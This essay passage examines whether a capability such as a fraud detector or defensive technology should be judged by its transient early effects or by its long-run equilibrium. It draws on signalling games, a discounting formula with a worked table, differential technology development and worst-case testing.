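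In *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information* (2002), the philosopher Brian Skyrms compared games, including the stag hunt and a bargaining game, with and without signals that players could send without directly lowering their payoffs. Signals greatly changed the *basins of attraction*, the sets of starting mixtures of strategies that lead to each outcome. In some new equilibria, the signals still carried information. But the large changes in the basins of the original equilibria came from information that the signals carried only before the population reached equilibrium.

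In a made-up stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag earn 4 each, a player who hunts stag alone earns 0, and hunting hare always earns 3. Without signals, hunting stag earns more than hunting hare only if more than 75% of the other players hunt stag. If 40% hunt stag at the start, stag hunters earn 1.6 on average and soon disappear.

Suppose instead that half the population wears red, and 80% of those people hunt stag with others in red and hare with everyone else. These stag hunters are the same 40% of the population, but now they earn 3.2 when they meet someone in red and 3 otherwise. Everyone else earns 3, so the stag hunters spread until the whole population wears red and hunts stag. The colour then carries no information because everyone wears it, and someone who saw only this final population would have no reason to think it had ever mattered.

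Skyrms's result covers games in which cooperation can sustain itself once it is common. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the red signal would be a secret handshake that exploiters could copy.

Temporary harm can have lasting effects too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between tools for hiding weapons programmes and tools for detecting them. It assumes that states are up to four times as likely to attempt a secret programme when detection falls far behind. This raised the model's ten-year risk measure from 0.26 to 0.36 in a scenario with disruptive AI, and more than tripled it in one with transformative AI. Those figures depend on the assumed fourfold increase, but the mechanism is plausible, because a state that builds a bomb while detection is behind will probably still have it after detection catches up.

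### What the transient is worth

Even when the transient changes nothing later, people live through it. Its importance depends on how long it lasts and how much weight later years receive. Let $a_0$ be a capability's yearly advantage at launch and $a_1$ its yearly advantage in the long run. Suppose the advantage moves smoothly from one to the other at rate $m$, and evaluators discount later benefits at rate $r$. The value of the whole path is

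$$V = \int_0^\infty \left[a_1 + (a_0-a_1)e^{-mt}\right]e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{a_1}{r} + \frac{a_0-a_1}{r+m}.$$

The advantage should be measured in something like average welfare, since the payoff gap can close while everyone is better off. The table uses a discount rate of 5% a year. Half of the change happens in about eight months when *m* = 1 and in about seven years when *m* = 0.1.

| Yearly advantage | Value if *m* = 1 | Value if *m* = 0.1 |
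|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10 to 0 | 9.5 | 66.7 |
| Stays at 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Falls from 10 to −1 | −9.5 | 53.3 |
| Rises from −5 to 1 | 14.3 | −20 |

If exploiters adapt quickly, a small permanent advantage is worth about twice as much as one that starts ten times larger and vanishes. If they adapt slowly, the vanishing advantage is worth more than three times as much as the permanent one. The two are worth the same at *m* = 0.45, when half the vanishing advantage is gone in about a year and a half. An evaluator who knew only the long-run values, 0 and 1, would rank the permanent advantage higher however quickly exploiters adapt.

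If people drop other precautions while a capability works, they can end up worse off than before once it stops working, as in the third row. The last row applies to tools that help attackers first. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that extra investment tends to benefit attackers when overall investment is low. Such a tool is worth having if the attackers' advantage is brief, but slow adaptation can make it harmful overall.

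Multiplying the value by *r* turns it into an equivalent constant yearly advantage:

$$rV = \frac{r\,a_0 + m\,a_1}{r+m}.$$

This is a weighted average of the effect at launch and the long-run effect. With *r* = 0.05 and *m* = 1, the long-run effect gets about 95% of the weight. With *m* = 0.1, it gets two thirds. The long-run standard is therefore a good approximation when adaptation is fast compared with the discount rate, unless the effect at launch is so large that it matters even at 5% of the weight, as in the first row of the table.

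Some philosophers object to discounting because they think a benefit matters no less when someone receives it later. Without discounting, any permanent advantage eventually outweighs any temporary one. But *r* can also include the chance that something unrelated makes the capability irrelevant, which doesn't involve caring less about later people. Suppose that new technology replaces the capability after two years on average, which adds 0.5 to *r*. The vanishing advantage is then worth 6.5 with fast adaptation and 15.4 with slow adaptation, while the permanent one is worth only 1.8 because the capability is usually replaced before the permanent advantage can catch up.

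The formula has limits. Exploiters may adapt suddenly, as when someone publishes a working attack. The long-run advantage may also depend on what happens before equilibrium, as it did when the detector got honest traders past 12.5%.

### Can anyone predict the equilibrium?

The detector example had two possible outcomes, but most real situations probably have more. As with the arrangements in CoopEval, an evaluator can't tell from a list of equilibria which one a population will reach.

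Exploiters may also find a strategy that the model omits. Even people who know a technology well have misjudged how others would use it. Sandberg recounts that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of Ufimtsev's book in developing the stealth bomber.

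It can be hard to tell whether a technology is defensive. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles. The disagreement over the shield was about how each side would adapt. Although it sounds defensive, many analysts thought it would make the United States more willing to strike first, and that the Soviet Union might act rashly in response.

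Small errors in estimating speed can also produce large errors in a forecast. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a system with several layers of defence, in which defenders try to detect attackers before they get through. In this model, a small change in the relative speed of the two sides had the same effect on the chance of a breach as an exponential change in the number of attacks. The paper adds that AI's effect on these speeds is hard to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that developing AI for defence can unpredictably shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

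According to Sandberg, prediction is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining features, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. People could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Similarly, we can fairly safely predict that fraudsters will copy a badge that is only a picture, but it is much harder to predict how they will respond to a new kind of contract.

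The objection that long-run outcomes are unpredictable counts against using a predicted equilibrium as the only evidence, but it doesn't show that long-run effects should count for less. An outcome can be important even if nobody can forecast it, and evaluators who ignore long-run effects for this reason may just be measuring what is easy to measure.

### The case for early effects

The best argument for early effects is about the order in which capabilities arrive. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose reducing risks by changing the relative timing of technologies. Developers and governments might delay technologies that increase a risk and speed up three kinds that reduce it:

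- safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself;
- defensive technologies, which reduce its harm without modifying it;
- substitutes, which provide similar benefits with less risk.

When technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose that a tool for forging sellers' identities appears in year five and does 10 units of damage a year until the marketplace has a reliable identity check. The tool does no damage if the check arrives in year three, but 30 units if it arrives in year eight. Both histories end with the same two technologies and the same equilibrium, so the long-run standard rates them equally.

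Sandberg gives a much larger example. There is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas. The order in which technologies arrive can also affect the long-run outcome, because the first may set the standard, attract the users that later ones need, or shape the regulations.

Forethought applies the same reasoning to AI. It wants governments to encourage systems that help with forecasting, policy advice and negotiation before more dangerous systems arrive, so that people can make better decisions during the most difficult period. A capability that helps for only five years could be very valuable if those are the years when those decisions are made. The decisions may be hard to reverse by the time exploiters catch up.

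A series of temporary advantages can also give cooperators a lasting one. If a marketplace introduces a new detector every year, and each starts with an advantage of 10 that fades at *m* = 1, the average advantage is about 6.3 for as long as the new detectors keep coming, even though each detector has a long-run value of zero. Like the cycle of badges and forgeries, this works only if cooperators can keep finding replacements.

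But the argument from timing doesn't support judging a capability by its measured effect in the first month. Sandbrink and colleagues say their approach requires people to anticipate a technology's impacts and to be able to change its timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible, and do so again in a later version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Someone who wants the identity check to arrive before the forgery tool has to foresee the forgery tool, which an early trial of the check wouldn't reveal.

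Timing can also be hard to control. Sandberg notes that long investment in solar power helped bring down the price of panels, by about 20% each time the total volume shipped doubled. Slowing a technology down is usually harder than speeding it up. In a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, Sandbrink and colleagues warn that delay may be difficult unless a single developer or a few coordinating developers lead the field. In their working paper, they are more hopeful about acting late, and find that the approach may still be useful after a harmful technology has spread widely.

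### Worst-case tests and repeated checks

Supporters of the long-run standard can respond to the problem of prediction by assuming that exploiters will do whatever is worst for cooperators, in line with Carlini and colleagues' advice about adaptive attackers. If a capability still helps under that assumption, evaluators don't need to know which strategy exploiters will choose or how quickly they will find it.

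Judging a capability by its long-run equilibrium is very useful when the capability passes, but we learn much less when it fails. An advantage that falls from 10 to 0 over many years fails a test against the best possible exploiter, while a constant advantage of 1 passes. Yet if exploiters adapt slowly, the falling advantage is worth over three times as much. Spam filters would also fail, although they make email usable. If the testers overlook a way to cheat, the result isn't a true worst case.

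Nielsen instead suggests continuing to re-evaluate whether a technology makes people safer and getting independent opinions from varied sources. Repeated measurements could also show how fast exploiters are adapting. Suppose yearly tests find advantages of 10, 6 and 4. The advantage fell by 4 and then by 2, so if the drops keep halving, it will level off at 2.

However, a 10% error in the third measurement can greatly change such forecasts. The same method would predict that the advantage will disappear if the measurement were 3.6, but that a permanent advantage of 3.3 will remain if it were 4.4. With the 5% discount rate, the capability would be worth about 18 in the first case and 74 in the second. A fourth or fifth measurement would help, but by then exploiters have done much of their adapting.

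Waiting also makes it harder to act on the answer. The think tank Demos Helsinki describes this problem, the *Collingridge dilemma*. When a technology is new, few people know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

A small trial can overstate how long an advantage will last, because exploiters may not bother to adapt to it. Suppose that working out how to beat a detector costs a fraudster 100, and that each fraud it would otherwise have stopped earns 1.5. If the detector protects only 50 of the trades the fraudster could target, beating it earns at most 75, so the fraudster leaves it alone. If it protects 5,000, beating it could earn 7,500. The advantage would seem to last during the trial, then end soon after the full launch. Paying skilled testers to attack the detector during the trial would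 give a better idea of how long the advantage will last.

Repeated checks are most useful when people can withdraw the capability. A marketplace can switch off a failing detector, so good early results and regular retesting may be enough to justify launching one. Evaluators need much better evidence about what exploiters will eventually do with a capability that nobody can take back, such as a published method or a model that others have downloaded. The Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching material recommends considering the risks at each decision about research or publication, and being cautious because such decisions are often irreversible.
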